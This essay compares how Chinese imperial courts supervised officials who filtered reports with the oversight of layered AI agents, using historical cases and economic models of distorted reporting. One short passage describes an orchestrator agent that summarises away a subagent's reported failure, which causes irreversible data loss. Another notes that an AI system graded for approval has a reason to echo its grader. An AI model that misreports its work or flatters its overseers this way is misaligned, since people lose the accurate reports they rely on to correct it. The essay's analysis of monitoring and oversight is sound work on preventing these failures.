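# How imperial courts supervised officials who controlled their information, and what this implies for layered AI agents

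## Ruling through reports

Emperors of China governed mainly through written documents. An official who had news or wanted a decision wrote a memorial, a formal report or petition to the throne. The emperor answered with a rescript, a written reply that was often only a few words in red ink. Most of what he knew about the country beyond the palace came from memorials, written by the officials whose work he was supposed to judge.

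The number of reports alone made supervision difficult. The Hongwu Emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, reportedly received 1,660 memorials on 3,391 separate matters in eight days of 1384. Accounts agree on these totals but not on the number of days. Samurai Archives, a history wiki that takes the figure from a textbook by Conrad Schirokauer, gives ten. That is about 424 matters a day over eight days, or 339 over ten. If the emperor worked ten hours a day without a break, he had about 85 seconds for each matter over eight days, or 106 over ten. Nobody can read, check and decide at either rate for long.

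Some memorials were also very long. In 1375 Ru Taisu, a secretary in the Ministry of Justice, submitted one of 17,000 characters. The emperor got as far as character 16,370 and had Ru flogged for two harsh remarks. The next day he listened to the rest, adopted four of Ru's proposals and praised the last 500 characters as a model. He admitted that he had been wrong to lose his temper, but blamed Ru for taking so long to reach the point. An aide could have saved the emperor time and spared Ru the flogging by passing on only those 500 characters, but if the aide had cut them instead, the emperor would not have known that everything of value was missing.

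The founder had increased his own workload by abolishing the Central Secretariat, which, under a chancellor, had stood between him and the ministries. In 1378, according to *外廷、內府與科道*, a Chinese-language history of how the Ming balanced its central offices against one another, he told the ministries to stop clearing their business with the Secretariat. In 1380 he executed the chancellor, Hu Weiyong, and abolished the office. He still needed intermediaries. By December 1381 he was ordering scholars of the Hanlin Academy, the court's literary institute, to examine and criticise the memorials of other offices, and in 1382 he appointed several of these scholars as grand secretaries to help him.

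### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. The problem arises when the agent knows more about the work than the principal does and also wants something at least slightly different. Either condition alone would be manageable. An agent with exactly the ruler's aims could keep all the knowledge and do little harm, and the ruler could correct a disloyal agent whose work was fully visible.

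A county magistrate might report that a flood has ruined the harvest and ask the court to remit his county's taxes. The flood may have been severe, or it may have been modest and the magistrate had pocketed the money for repairing the dykes. The court can't tell which from his report, since he would blame the flood in either case. The emperor's policies also affect what magistrates report. They will report fewer bad harvests if he punishes them for those harvests, and more floods if he grants every request for remission.

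How often a court must expose false reports depends on what the magistrate stands to gain and lose by lying. Let *g* be his gain from a false report that passes, *L* his loss if it is exposed, and *p* the chance of exposure. He gains on average by lying when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pL*, or equivalently when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the gain is worth 100 ounces of silver and the punishment is as bad as losing 900, the court must expose at least one false report in ten to remove the average gain from lying.

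A flogging costs less than an inspection, but raising the penalty *L* also frightens officials who have made honest mistakes into hiding them. The ruler only partly controls *p*, which depends on what the magistrate's neighbours, superiors and clerks choose to report. A magistrate who shares his gains with them can push *p* close to zero.

### Observing, selecting and wording

A gatekeeper is an intermediary who decides what information reaches the principal, when, and in what form. This definition covers three powers: observing what the principal cannot, choosing what to report, and wording the report. Distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one often does not affect the others.

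The emperor relied on magistrates to report local conditions, such as the state of a river, that he could not check himself. By the end of the Qing, the last dynasty, some magistrates had up to 300,000 people in their charge, according to a teaching guide from Columbia University. Under the "rule of avoidance", an official could not serve in his home province or in one next to it, and he usually moved on after about three years. The rule kept him from favouring his own relatives and neighbours, but it also meant that he arrived as a stranger, sometimes unable to speak the local language. He therefore relied on clerks who stayed in place, and often could not check their work. In Ming times such clerks outnumbered ranked officials by at least four to one.

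Selection is the choice of which observations to send up, and how soon. In 1377 the Ming founder set up an Office of Transmission so that the Secretariat could not control what he read. Its staff copied incoming memorials and sent him the originals, and officials in the provinces and the capital were not allowed to submit memorials by any other route. The office numbered the official papers it verified, presented most memorials together at the morning audience, and could interrupt at any hour with urgent business. Someone therefore had to decide what counted as urgent, and the office became a gatekeeper like the Secretariat it was meant to bypass. The founder once berated a director of the office for failing to report several memorials, and told him that many states had fallen because their rulers did not know the people's affairs.

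He at least found out about those memorials. Selective reporting is hard to detect because when a report is missing, it looks as if there was nothing to report, unless someone keeps a numbered list of the reports sent and compares it with those that arrived.

Officials who can reword reports can do as much damage as those who can suppress them. *外廷、內府與科道* describes a small change of procedure at the Office of Transmission. At first, staff had to deliver sealed petitions to the emperor and open them in front of him. Later they could open them in their own hall and write an abridged copy before reporting, so the emperor might see their wording before the petitioner's. For example, a petition might state that a dyke gave way a month after the magistrate certified it as sound, and that three hundred people drowned. A clerk could shorten this to "flooding in one county, relief under way", which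 would be true but would omit the deaths and the magistrate's certification.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A second observer at the river helps against a lying magistrate, but not against a clerk who handles both reports. A register shows if a memorial never arrived, but not if a clerk softened it on the way. The emperor can get around the softening by insisting on the original text, but then he again has 424 matters a day to deal with.

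### The state behind the paper

The emperor stood at the top. His inner court consisted of the eunuchs and women of the palace, and advisers he chose himself. The outer court was the regular government. Its core was the Six Ministries: Personnel, Revenue, Rites, War, Justice and Works. The Censorate worked alongside the ministries, inspecting and impeaching officials.

The Ming founder wanted these offices evenly matched, so that none would dare dominate the others, and he wanted all business to come to the throne. The plan concerned information as much as power, since no minister would know enough to mislead him about the overall situation. But only the emperor was in a position to combine what the offices knew. In 1369 the founder had warned that a ruler who used eunuchs as his eyes and ears would find his eyes and ears blocked, yet he kept enlarging their agencies. Under his successors,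 secretaries who drafted replies and eunuchs who handled the papers took over much of the combining.

Outside the capital, the Ming had thirteen provinces and two metropolitan areas, divided into prefectures and then into about 1,400 counties. From 1376 each province had separate offices for civil administration, the army and surveillance, so that no single governor controlled everything the court heard from the province. The population in the 1380s was over 60 million, or roughly 43,000 people per county. Officials across the empire reported to central offices in Beijing that, late in the dynasty, had only a little over a thousand officials and about 1,200 clerks.

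The main dynasties, with the features that bear on reporting, are these:

- Qin, 221–206 BC. The first unified empire, which governed through appointed officials in commanderies and counties.
- Han, 202 BC–AD 220. Its edicts and petitions set the basic pattern of official paperwork.
- Tang, 618–907. Three central departments and six ministries divided the work of making and carrying out decisions.
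- Song, 960–1279. A memorial of 1101 complained that the capital had seventy intelligence officers with ten agents each, and that each agent probably had ten informants. That would make some 7,000 informants in one city.
- Ming, 1368–1644. The founder abolished the chancellor and took over direct control of the ministries.
- Qing, 1644–1912. Its Manchu rulers kept most of the Ming machinery and added sealed palace memorials, which bypassed it.

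Centuries of division separate the Han from the Tang, and the Mongol Yuan dynasty came between the Song and the Ming, whose founder kept a good deal of the Yuan's structure. Attempts to constrain the centre through procedure are much older than the Ming. Zhang Guogang 張國剛 (2026), in *從三公九卿到三省六部*, a study of central government from the Han to the Tang, interprets the Tang's three departments as an effort to build technical restraints into decisions made under an emperor. On Zhang's account, the system was already falling into disuse by the early 740s. A longer-lasting change came under the Qing, when palace memorials gradually replaced routine ones as the main channel between emperor and officials around the 1730s. Ma Zimu 馬子木 (2025) traces this shift in *晚明清初文書行政內廷路線考述* and finds forerunners in the secret memorials of the last Ming reign.

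The population kept growing under the Qing, while the layers of officials above it stayed much the same. Columbia University's guide puts the population at around 100 million when the Qing took power, about 300 million at the start of the nineteenth century and close to 400 million at the end of the dynasty. It also credits the inherited institutions with holding a working state together throughout. This is some evidence that government through filtered reports was workable, even though it was often misinformed.

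### The same shape in software

Some AI systems now have a similar structure. A person gives a goal to one AI agent, the orchestrator, which divides the task among other agents, the subagents, and combines their results into an answer. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, examines some of the work and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Suppose someone asks such a system to move the family photographs to a new storage service and then clear the old drive. A subagent copies eleven of the twelve folders, but the last one times out, and the subagent reports the failure. The orchestrator merges that report with several others and sends the person one line: "Photos moved, ready to clear the old drive." The person agrees, and a year of pictures is lost. The subagent's report was accurate and complete, so the error was entirely in the final message. A monitor could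 have caught it only with access to the subagent's report. This can happen even if the orchestrator has no aim of its own, because any summary has to leave things out and may omit something important.

### What the historical record can support

China's archives are rich, but they survive unevenly. For the Qing, Harvard University's *The Grand Council Record Book* describes a running list of the memorials, edicts and court letters that passed through the Grand Council, the emperors' inner-court staff, from the start of the Qianlong reign in 1736 to the end of the dynasty. Historians can use the list to follow the part of the daily document traffic that went through the Council.

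Much of the evidence on the Ming comes from selections made for a purpose. A Boston College note describes the most important collection of Ming memorials arranged by topic, which contains 3,145 texts by 430 senior officials. Many of its editors' sources no longer survive. The editors were Ming loyalists working as disaster approached, and they favoured practical questions of government, especially national security. The collection covers a dynasty that lasted 276 years, but at the pace of 1384, 3,145 memorials would have reached the emperor in about fifteen days. Junior officials and routine business barely appear in it.

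Another problem is that scholar-officials wrote most of the chronicles, and they had interests in the story. Hanlin academicians worked on the Veritable Records, the court's official account of each reign, and their academy was also the usual route to becoming a grand secretary. When such men describe eunuchs as liars and usurpers, they are describing their rivals. They may well be right, but the eunuchs' side is much less well recorded. Even basic facts about the palace can be unreliable. *外廷、內府與科道* points to a eunuch office that the founder created in 1369 and a later emperor renamed in 1426, yet the Veritable Records omit it from their lists for the reorganisations of 1395 and 1397. The most likely explanation is that the compilers made a mistake. The dynasty's official history bases its description of the eunuch agencies largely on a single work, which reflects conditions about two centuries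 after the founder.

History also offers no controlled trials. Between 1380 and 1382 the Ming founder abolished the Secretariat, split the military command, reorganised the Censorate and appointed grand secretaries. If his information got better or worse afterwards, historians can't tell which of those changes caused it.

The hardest limit to overcome is that the chronicles record only deceptions that were eventually exposed, for instance because a rival informed on the official or a dyke burst. Historians can learn from these cases how a safeguard was broken, and sometimes who broke it, but not how often this happened, because officials who were never caught left only satisfactory reports.

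## Why reports change as they move up a hierarchy

Historians can't tell from the archives how many false reports succeeded, but models of organisations can predict when reports are likely to be distorted and roughly how much. Economists have studied three causes. Every handover loses some content, even when everyone is honest. Officials with interests of their own have reason to keep their reports vague. And officials whose careers depend on a superior's opinion have reason to tell him what he already believes.

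### Loss at each handover

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass drawings and short passages along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl turned into a recognisable cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few reproductions, and opinions sometimes became their opposites. The participants could still be satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

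The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that the same process affects large firms. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If that fraction is α at every level, α^*k* of the original intentions survives *k* handovers. The same arithmetic applies to reports on their way up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, give an example in which 90 percent of a message survives one handover and 95 percent of that survives the next, so 85.5 percent arrives.

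A Ming county report could pass through the prefecture, the provincial office, the Office of Transmission, the grand secretaries and the palace eunuchs before the emperor saw it, which makes six handovers. If each handover preserves half the content, less than 2 percent reaches the emperor. If each preserves 90 percent, 53 percent reaches him. For 90 percent to reach him, each handover must preserve more than 98 percent.

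Gordon Tullock, another economist, named the process after a children's game, "whispering down the lane", in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he expected error to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also with the complexity of the message.

Removing layers means a report changes hands fewer times, but it gives each remaining official more to read. A Ming province or metropolitan area had about 93 counties on average. Without prefectures, a county's report would have changed hands one time fewer, but the average provincial office would have had to deal directly with about 93 magistrates.

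Whether a shorter chain of reporting is better depends on how much accuracy an official loses when he has more subordinates. With ten subordinates per superior, a hundred workers are two handovers from the top, and with five they are three. If each superior with ten subordinates passes on 85 percent of what he should, 72 percent reaches the top. The longer chain does better only if superiors with five subordinates each pass on at least 90 percent.

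Williamson expected control to weaken as an organization grows, even if every subordinate shared his superior's aims. One reason is that a superior who is already fully occupied can take in new information only by giving up some of the old detail.

Marris and Mueller disputed the multiplication in a 1980 model that allowed effective monitoring to correct errors along the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because they think a copy can't be more faithful than its original. They seem to overlook ways of correcting a faulty copy. A prefect who knows the county can restore a garbled place name, and an office that keeps the original can compare it with the copy, but Bartlett's participants could do neither.

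Ming clerks also copied documents, and a written copy can pass through six offices almost intact. The arithmetic therefore applies much better to summaries than to documents, though an emperor with 85 seconds for each matter had to rely heavily on summaries.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They conclude from a computer simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the person at the top lacks the information even to diagnose what is wrong. The Ming and the Qing each lasted more than two and a half centuries, so if this conclusion is right, an organisation can take a long time to become uncontrollable.

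### Compression and biased selection

A report that keeps more of its original content can still give a less accurate picture. Suppose a county has 128 things to report, 64 of them good news and 64 bad. If each of six offices cuts the report in half without favouring either kind, the emperor receives one good item and one bad. He knows very little, but the balance is right. If each office instead passes on all the good news and half of the bad, he receives 65 items, only one of them bad. He then has over thirty times as much information as in the first case, but a much less accurate picture of the county.

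Even-handed summarizing does the least harm when readers know they are seeing a summary and can ask for the rest, but it can still mislead them. A contributor to Econlib once described a violent blizzard to students in Louisiana, few of whom were familiar with snow, as a "hurricane with snow". The phrase conveyed the danger in three words, but a student who took it literally and passed it on would have reported something false, even though no one meant to deceive.

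Officials' careers give them several motives for biased selection. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, sorted officials by what they want. "Climbers" seek power, income and prestige, "conservers" want to keep what they have, and "zealots" are loyal to a narrow policy. Climbers have reason to leave out their failures, conservers to leave out anything that might prompt a reorganisation, and zealots to leave out evidence against their policy.

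These omissions needn't cancel out. Downs expected distortions to accumulate with the number of levels under many common conditions, giving those at the top a picture that was too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions. Mises Wire applies a similar point of Tullock's to a president who reads a two-page memo that summarizes the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence agents. The president is better informed than anyone else only if everyone along the way had a reason to pass up the truest version, but their promotion depended on pleasing their superiors.

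A court can tell whether a clerk left things out from haste or self-interest by comparing a sample of original reports with their summaries. A hurried clerk should omit good and bad news alike, while a self-interested clerk will omit more of one than the other. This works only if the originals survive and someone other than the clerk picks the sample.

### Strategic vagueness

So far we have assumed that the recipient of a report takes it at face value. An experienced ruler would know that magistrates exaggerate flood damage, and would allow for it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an informed person can convey to someone who knows exactly how he is biased.

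In their model, a sender knows a fact that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't check it. In the standard example, the fact is a number *m*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants his action to equal *m*, and the sender wants it to equal *m* + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action he wants.

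Let *m* be the share of a county's harvest that a flood has destroyed, and let the action be the share of the county's taxes that the court waives. The court wants to waive a share equal to *m*, while the magistrate wants it to waive ten percentage points more, so *b* = 0.1.

Exact figures can't be credible here. If the court believed them, a magistrate who had lost 40 percent would report 50. If the court subtracted ten points from every claim, he would report 60. But he can credibly report which of a few broad ranges the loss falls in, provided the ranges are wide enough that claiming the next one up would get him more than he wants.

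The court's best response to a reported range is to act on its midpoint. A magistrate whose loss falls exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between their midpoints, since otherwise magistrates with losses just below or just above the boundary would misreport. His ideal action is the boundary plus *b*, so that point must be halfway between the two midpoints. This requires each range to be 4*b* wider than the one below it.

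If the lowest range has width *x*, the widths of *N* ranges add up to *Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This sum must equal 1, because the ranges fill the interval from 0 to 1. Since *x* must be positive, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1, which limits how many ranges there can be.

For *b* = 0.1, two ranges give 0.4, which is below the limit of 1, and three give 1.2, which is above it, so the magistrate can send at most two distinct messages. With two ranges, 2*x* + 0.4 = 1, which puts the cut at *x* = 0.3. He reports "minor" for losses below 30 percent and "serious" for losses above it. The court remits 15 percent of the taxes for a "minor" report and 65 percent for a "serious" one. When the loss is exactly 30 percent, he would like the court to remit 40 percent, which is 25 points from either amount.

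The official tells no lies under this arrangement, but a disagreement of only ten points removes most of the detail from his report. The court can't distinguish a loss of 35 percent from one of 95 percent. Its typical error (the root mean square) is about 18 percentage points, compared with 29 if it received no report.

The magistrate loses too. If he could commit to reporting the exact figure, the court would always remit ten points less than he wanted. Under the two-message arrangement, the remission typically differs from what he wants by about 20 points. Both sides would gain from an honest report, but neither can make one believable.

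Officials can report in finer detail when they disagree less with the court, but the detail increases slowly. A bias of 0.05 allows three messages, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or above, only one message is possible, so the court learns nothing from it. Crawford and Sobel also show, under somewhat stronger assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' interests come closer, provided the two sides settle on the most detailed arrangement available. This gives a court reason to choose officials for shared aims as well as ability.

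The formula gives an upper limit on how informative reports can be, and they can always be less informative. If a court ignores every report, for example, the magistrate has no reason to write careful ones. The model leaves out punishment. A court that might inspect the fields and flog a magistrate for exaggerating can get more detail out of him, so the model fits best where inspection is impossible or comes too late.

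### Telling the superior what he already believes

The magistrates in the flood example want more money than the court wants to give. Other officials may have no stake in the answer and care only about their superior's approval. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that a sensible employer can create this problem while trying to make people work harder.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the model. A boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the cost of rebuilding a dyke, and has a rough opinion about it. A worker can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his finding. The boss wants to reward careful work, but he can't observe it and nobody will ever learn the true cost, so he can only compare the finding with his own opinion.

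Paying a worker for agreeing with the boss is reasonable in that situation. The boss's opinion has some connection with the truth, so a careful finding will on average be closer to that opinion than a careless one. If the worker doesn't know what the boss thinks, he does best by investigating properly and reporting what he found.

Once a surveyor has some idea of what the minister thinks, the same payment rewards him for guessing. Suppose he finds that the dyke will cost 60,000 ounces of silver, but has heard that the minister expects 40,000. If he is certain of the minister's opinion, he earns most by reporting 40,000, which he could have done without visiting the river. If he is unsure, he might report 50,000. The minister would then think the survey had roughly confirmed his view, when the figure was partly based on that view.

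Stronger rewards for agreement make subordinates work harder but also conform more. Prendergast therefore finds that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. He also expects conformity to lead to more centralised decisions, which makes sense because a boss has little reason to delegate to people who repeat his views.

Supervising the supervisor may not help. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, consider bosses who favour particular workers, and warn that checking a boss's judgements directly can itself create yes-men. They expect firms to make pay less sensitive to performance and to rely on bureaucratic rules, even when everyone can see that the rules sometimes reward the wrong person.

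The model applies only when the worker has some idea of the boss's opinion and the truth stays hidden. A minister can avoid much of the problem by keeping his estimate to himself, or by waiting for the dyke's final bill and rewarding surveyors for how close they came to it. An AI system trained to win a grader's approval has a similar incentive to match the grader's opinion when the grader can't check the answer.

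Advisers may lean towards a superior's view even without any reward for agreement. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser ranks the available projects as his principal does but ignores what the principal would gain by rejecting them all. For example, an official who wants the court to do something about a river may know that dredging would work better than a new dyke. If dredging looks unpromising to the emperor, an honest recommendation might lead him to do nothing, so the official recommends the dyke, which may leave both worse off.

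### The sorcery scare of 1768

In 1768, rumours spread south of the Yangtze that sorcerers were stealing people's souls, most notably by clipping men's queues. The queue was the long braid that the Qing required Chinese men to wear as a sign of submission, so a cut one could also suggest rebellion. Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) uses the episode to study how the Qing state worked.

The Qianlong Emperor feared that sedition lay behind the magic and made himself "detective-in-chief" (China Books Review, 2024). He had some reason for distrust, because provincial officials had treated the early cases as local rumour and had not reported them to him. He learned of the affair by other routes. From the palace, he could not easily tell a sceptical official who saw nothing worth reporting from a disloyal one who was hiding a plot.

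By mid-August the emperor was pressing officials to find the masterminds. The China Project's *The Emperor investigates soulstealing* (2020) reports that officials he had accused of incompetence, or possibly worse, reopened old cases and interrogated suspects under torture. Some suspects confessed and some died. History News Network adds that the officials who extracted these confessions were eager to show their loyalty, while frightened people turned on those at the margins of society.

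The emperor had made his opinion plain, and nobody could independently check how many sorcerers there were. Officials looked diligent if they reported a confession and risked looking complicit if they reported finding nothing. Prisoners were under even harsher pressure, because their torture was most likely to stop when they gave the answer the interrogator expected. The testimony that reached the emperor therefore repeated his own suspicion.

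When the emperor's senior councillors had the prisoners questioned again, the confessions proved unreliable, and the master sorcerers the prisoners had named could not be found where they were supposed to be. By autumn, according to The China Project, the case had collapsed. There had been no master sorcerer, no soul-stealing and no plot against the dynasty.

The episode fits Prendergast's logic closely, although he was writing about pay and the officials of 1768 feared disgrace. In his model, the boss starts with a rough but useful estimate, so a worker who echoes him repeats something connected to the truth. The scare was worse because the emperor's belief in an organised conspiracy had no such connection. But the deception lasted only months, because confessions contain names and places that other officials can check, and these confessions failed the checks.

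Kuhn treats the scare as an example of what he calls bureaucratic monarchy. No emperor could run the empire without officials who followed routine, but routine also limited what he could make them do and helped them avoid scrutiny. Accusations of political crime let him override it. They turned the question of whether a magistrate had handled a case properly into one of personal loyalty. Officials responded with caution, delay and a show of activity.

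Many officials doubted the sorcery from the start, and Kuhn gives them some credit for stalling, because it slowed a campaign that was hurting innocent people. But by stalling they also withheld information. To make his officials more candid after 1768, the emperor would have had to admit that those who irritated him most had been closest to the truth. According to China Books Review, the affair instead shook his confidence in the bureaucracy.

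### Downs's remedies and their costs

Downs thought that duplicate channels and ways to bypass intermediate levels look wasteful but are necessary, because without them top officials can't tell how much the official channel distorts information. His fuller treatment, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), also covers discounting, in which a superior who knows which way a subordinate is biased can correct for it.

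Overlapping sources work well against accidental loss. If one chain of six handovers delivers 53 percent of the content, two chains that lose content independently deliver 78 percent between them. But the ruler has to pay two sets of officials, read two sets of reports, and find out which is right when they conflict. Downs observed that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to create another.

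The benefit of consulting several sources shrinks if they rely on the same clerk or rumour, and it can vanish if they find it safer to agree with each other. In 1768, reports from several provinces did little to corroborate each other, because officials in all of them knew what the emperor wanted to hear. A more independent source may also be less loyal. Park and Squintani (2024) model a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser, whose information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own, and a more biased adviser who knows something new. If consulting them is even slightly burdensome, the leader may have to choose between them.

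Skipping layers avoids the intermediaries' errors but uses up the ruler's attention. Reading one report from each of his 1,400 counties, at 85 seconds apiece, would have taken the Ming founder 33 hours. *Axiom 6* (Nautilus Institute, 1999) summarizes Downs's general point that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from.

An intermediary may also improve reporting. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* models a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one. A senior whose bias is opposite to the junior's can improve communication by making the junior's reports less precise, because this weakens the junior's reasons to misreport. A minister who doesn't know his juniors' interests may do better to give full authority over them to a senior who does.

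Discounting takes little effort and needs no new officials, but it corrects only the average. In the flood example, the court discounts perfectly when it treats "serious" as a loss of 65 percent, yet it still can't tell a loss of 35 percent from one of 95 percent. The court also has to know how large the bias is and who else has corrected for it. Suppose a magistrate inflates a loss of 100 ounces to 125, and the prefecture takes off a fifth, which restores the true figure. If the province and the ministry each take off another fifth, unaware of the earlier correction, the court sees a loss of 64 ounces. If an honest magistrate reported 100, even one discount would reduce the figure to 80, and he would have good reason to claim 125 the next year.

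## Drafted replies and palace attendants

To avoid losing content at each handover, Ming officials copied the earlier report into the new one. A memorial from Sichuan, written between 1589 and 1591 and translated in Wang's *Dilemmas of Empire* (2017), shows how far they took this. Zhou Zhongliang, the magistrate of Qianwei County, was bringing up bloody phlegm and wanted to retire. The regulations did not let him ask the court himself, so his request went to the subprefecture above him, then to a circuit office, then to the provincial administration office, and finally to Li Shangsi, the grand coordinator of the province. Li sent it back down the chain with an order to investigate. The acting head of the subprefecture confirmed that Zhou was dangerously ill and not looking for an excuse. Li wrote to Beijing, 1,650 kilometres away, only after this answer had come back up the chain.

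Any of these offices could have held up the petition, but none of them had to reword it. Li quoted the provincial office, which quoted the circuit, which quoted the subprefecture, which quoted Zhou, so in principle the emperor could have read the magistrate's own description of his illness. Wang argues that offices days or months apart needed the same text in several places to keep their information consistent and to recognise forgeries, although some Ming reformers complained about the repetition and blamed it on lazy officials.

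Full quotation made memorials long, so someone in Beijing had to reduce each one to a decision. The people who did this gained the influence over wording that full quotation had kept from the provincial offices.

### From Sichuan to the red brush

Li wrote a routine memorial, the form that officials used for public business and stamped with their seals of office. Despite the name, routine memorials covered serious business. Academia Sinica's *Secret/Private Memorial* lists impeachments, army supplies and murders among the subjects that belonged in them under the Qing, who inherited the form from the Ming. Officials wrote about personal matters on a separate form without a seal. Even experienced officials confused the two, so the court abolished the separate form in 1748.

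The memorial went first to the Office of Transmission, which registered and copied it. The staff there could treat it as less urgent, fail to report it, or soften it in an abridged copy. They could also object to its form, since Ming codes prescribed a style for each kind of memorial. Under the Qing, according to Academia Sinica's *Routine Memorial*, a provincial memorial went forward only if its format was correct. A clerk who wanted to delay Li's memorial could therefore look for a mistake in its layout.

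Eunuchs from a document office under the Directorate of Ceremonial then took the memorial into the palace. The Directorate became the most powerful of the twenty-four eunuch agencies. *Studies of Directorate of Ceremonial in the Late Ming Dynasty* attributes the Directorate's rise to this work, because the eunuch who held its seal arranged the memorials for the emperor. He could keep the emperor from reading a memorial without destroying it, by putting it under many others.

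The memorial went from the palace to the Grand Secretariat, where a grand secretary wrote a proposed rescript, called the drafted reply, in black ink on a slip of paper and attached it to the memorial. For a request like Zhou's, the slip would probably have told the Ministry of Personnel to consider the matter and report back. The secretaries could delay a memorial, and they could steer the decision, since a draft that said only "noted" would block Zhou's request as effectively as a refusal. They had less room to misrepresent the facts, because the original memorial stayed with the slip.

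The emperor could approve the draft, ask for another, write his own reply or do nothing. An approved draft became a rescript once somebody copied it onto the memorial in red ink. From about 1586 the Wanli Emperor, who was quarrelling with his ministers over the choice of an heir, routinely ignored memorials. Wang points out that the government still collected taxes, held examinations and fought at least three major wars. But Li was asking for a retirement and a replacement, both of which needed the emperor's approval.

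A memorial and its rescript left the palace through the supervising secretaries. They worked in six small offices, each watching one ministry. They copied the rescript and could send back an order they considered improper, which delayed it and made the palace reconsider, but they could not write a different order themselves. Harvard's *Memorials Register summary of a routine memorial QL 25.12.8* describes their Qing successors as looking mainly for formal irregularities. These successors also summarised each memorial in registers that the Grand Secretariat kept for reference.

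Finally, the ministry had to act, but it could stall. If the rescript asked for its opinion, it answered with a new memorial that went through the palace again. In 1573 the senior grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng, tried to curb the stalling by making ministries list their orders with deadlines. The supervising secretaries and the Grand Secretariat kept copies of the lists, so a ministry could no longer let an order lapse unnoticed. The arrangement also made the ministries answerable to Zhang.

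Apart from the emperor, only the eunuchs handled a memorial both before and after the secretaries drafted a reply. They could decide when the memorial arrived, and later whether and how the reply went out.

### The work the founder left behind

The Ming founder had not meant secretaries or eunuchs to have this much influence. When he abolished the chief ministership in 1380, he raised the number of top agencies that only he could coordinate from three to twelve. Two years later he split the censors into twelve offices, which brought the total to twenty-three. He also decreed the death penalty for anyone who proposed restoring the chief ministership. The threat kept the post empty but did not remove the work of reading the papers.

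At first the grand secretaries mostly recorded the Hongwu Emperor's decisions. His son, the Yongle Emperor, gave them his correspondence to handle, and by the early 1430s they were attaching draft replies to memorials. In 1435 a seven-year-old boy inherited the throne. He was too young to govern, so the secretaries' drafting became normal procedure and remained so under adult emperors.

The secretaries held a fairly low rank and could neither give orders to the ministries nor demand reports from them. Their influence came from the slips of paper on which they drafted replies. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), which uses Chinese history to think about officials who sign what AI systems draft, explains that a well-written draft is hard to resist because approving it takes a moment, while rejecting it means working through the case again and writing a different reply.

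Suppose that approving a draft takes 20 seconds and checking one properly takes ten minutes. An emperor with 424 matters to settle in a ten-hour day can check 47 of them, or 11 percent, if he approves the rest unchecked. That is just above the one in ten needed to deter the lying magistrate, but it is enough only if the emperor chooses the 47 at random and every check uncovers the truth. If his attendants choose for him, they may pick only honest drafts.

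Niu goes further and argues that the draft effectively became the decision, which left the emperor only a ceremonial role. This seems too strong, since the Wanli Emperor frustrated his ministers for decades by leaving their proposals unanswered. The secretaries had gained the power to propose, but the emperor could still veto proposals by not answering them, although this blocked good proposals along with bad ones.

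Eunuchs gradually took over writing the emperor's replies in red ink. The dynasty's founder had forbidden them to learn to read or to meddle in politics, and had put up an iron plate in the palace stating the second ban. But in 1426 his great-grandson opened a palace school for eunuchs, with teachers from the Hanlin Academy.

Liu Ruoyu, a eunuch who had worked in the Directorate of Ceremonial, described the daily routine in a memoir he wrote in prison in the last years of the dynasty. The emperor answered a few memorials in his own hand. The eunuchs divided up the rest and copied the secretaries' drafts onto them in red, correcting the occasional miswritten character. On this account they were little more than copyists. Liu had good reason to play down their power, since he had been imprisoned for his association with the eunuch Wei Zhongxian. But even if his account was accurate, a ministry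 that received a rescript in red could not easily tell whether the emperor had chosen the words, glanced at them or never seen them.

A draft also had no force until a eunuch copied it, so a secretary who wanted results needed the copyists' goodwill. According to *Studies of Directorate of Ceremonial in the Late Ming Dynasty*, the Directorate was almost as powerful as the Grand Secretariat by the later Ming. Within a few generations of the founder removing a powerful minister, these two groups were sharing that minister's work.

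### From Zhao Gao to Wei Zhongxian

The best-known Chinese story about a gatekeeper is set in 207 BC, some sixteen centuries before the Ming, at the court of the Second Emperor of Qin. The historian Sima Qian recorded it about a hundred years later. The chancellor, Zhao Gao, wanted to rebel but was not sure that the officials would obey him, so he tested them by bringing in a deer and calling it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao later found legal pretexts to prosecute those who had said "deer".

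As Niu points out, Zhao's lie about the animal had to be blatant to work as a test. If he had lied about something doubtful, an official might have agreed with him honestly. An official who agreed about the deer showed that he would side with Zhao against what he could see for himself. The test also affected anyone who wanted to warn the emperor about the rebellion in the east, which Zhao had been calling harmless. He now knew that his colleagues would probably not back him up. From then on the emperor could question ten officials and learn no more than he would from one. Soon afterwards Zhao forced the emperor to kill himself.

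Sima Qian gives two different versions of the story. In the second, all the attendants say "horse", and the emperor decides that he must be deluded and sends for a diviner. The scene may have been embellished, so it is safer to use it as an illustration of how public intimidation works than as evidence of what happened that day.

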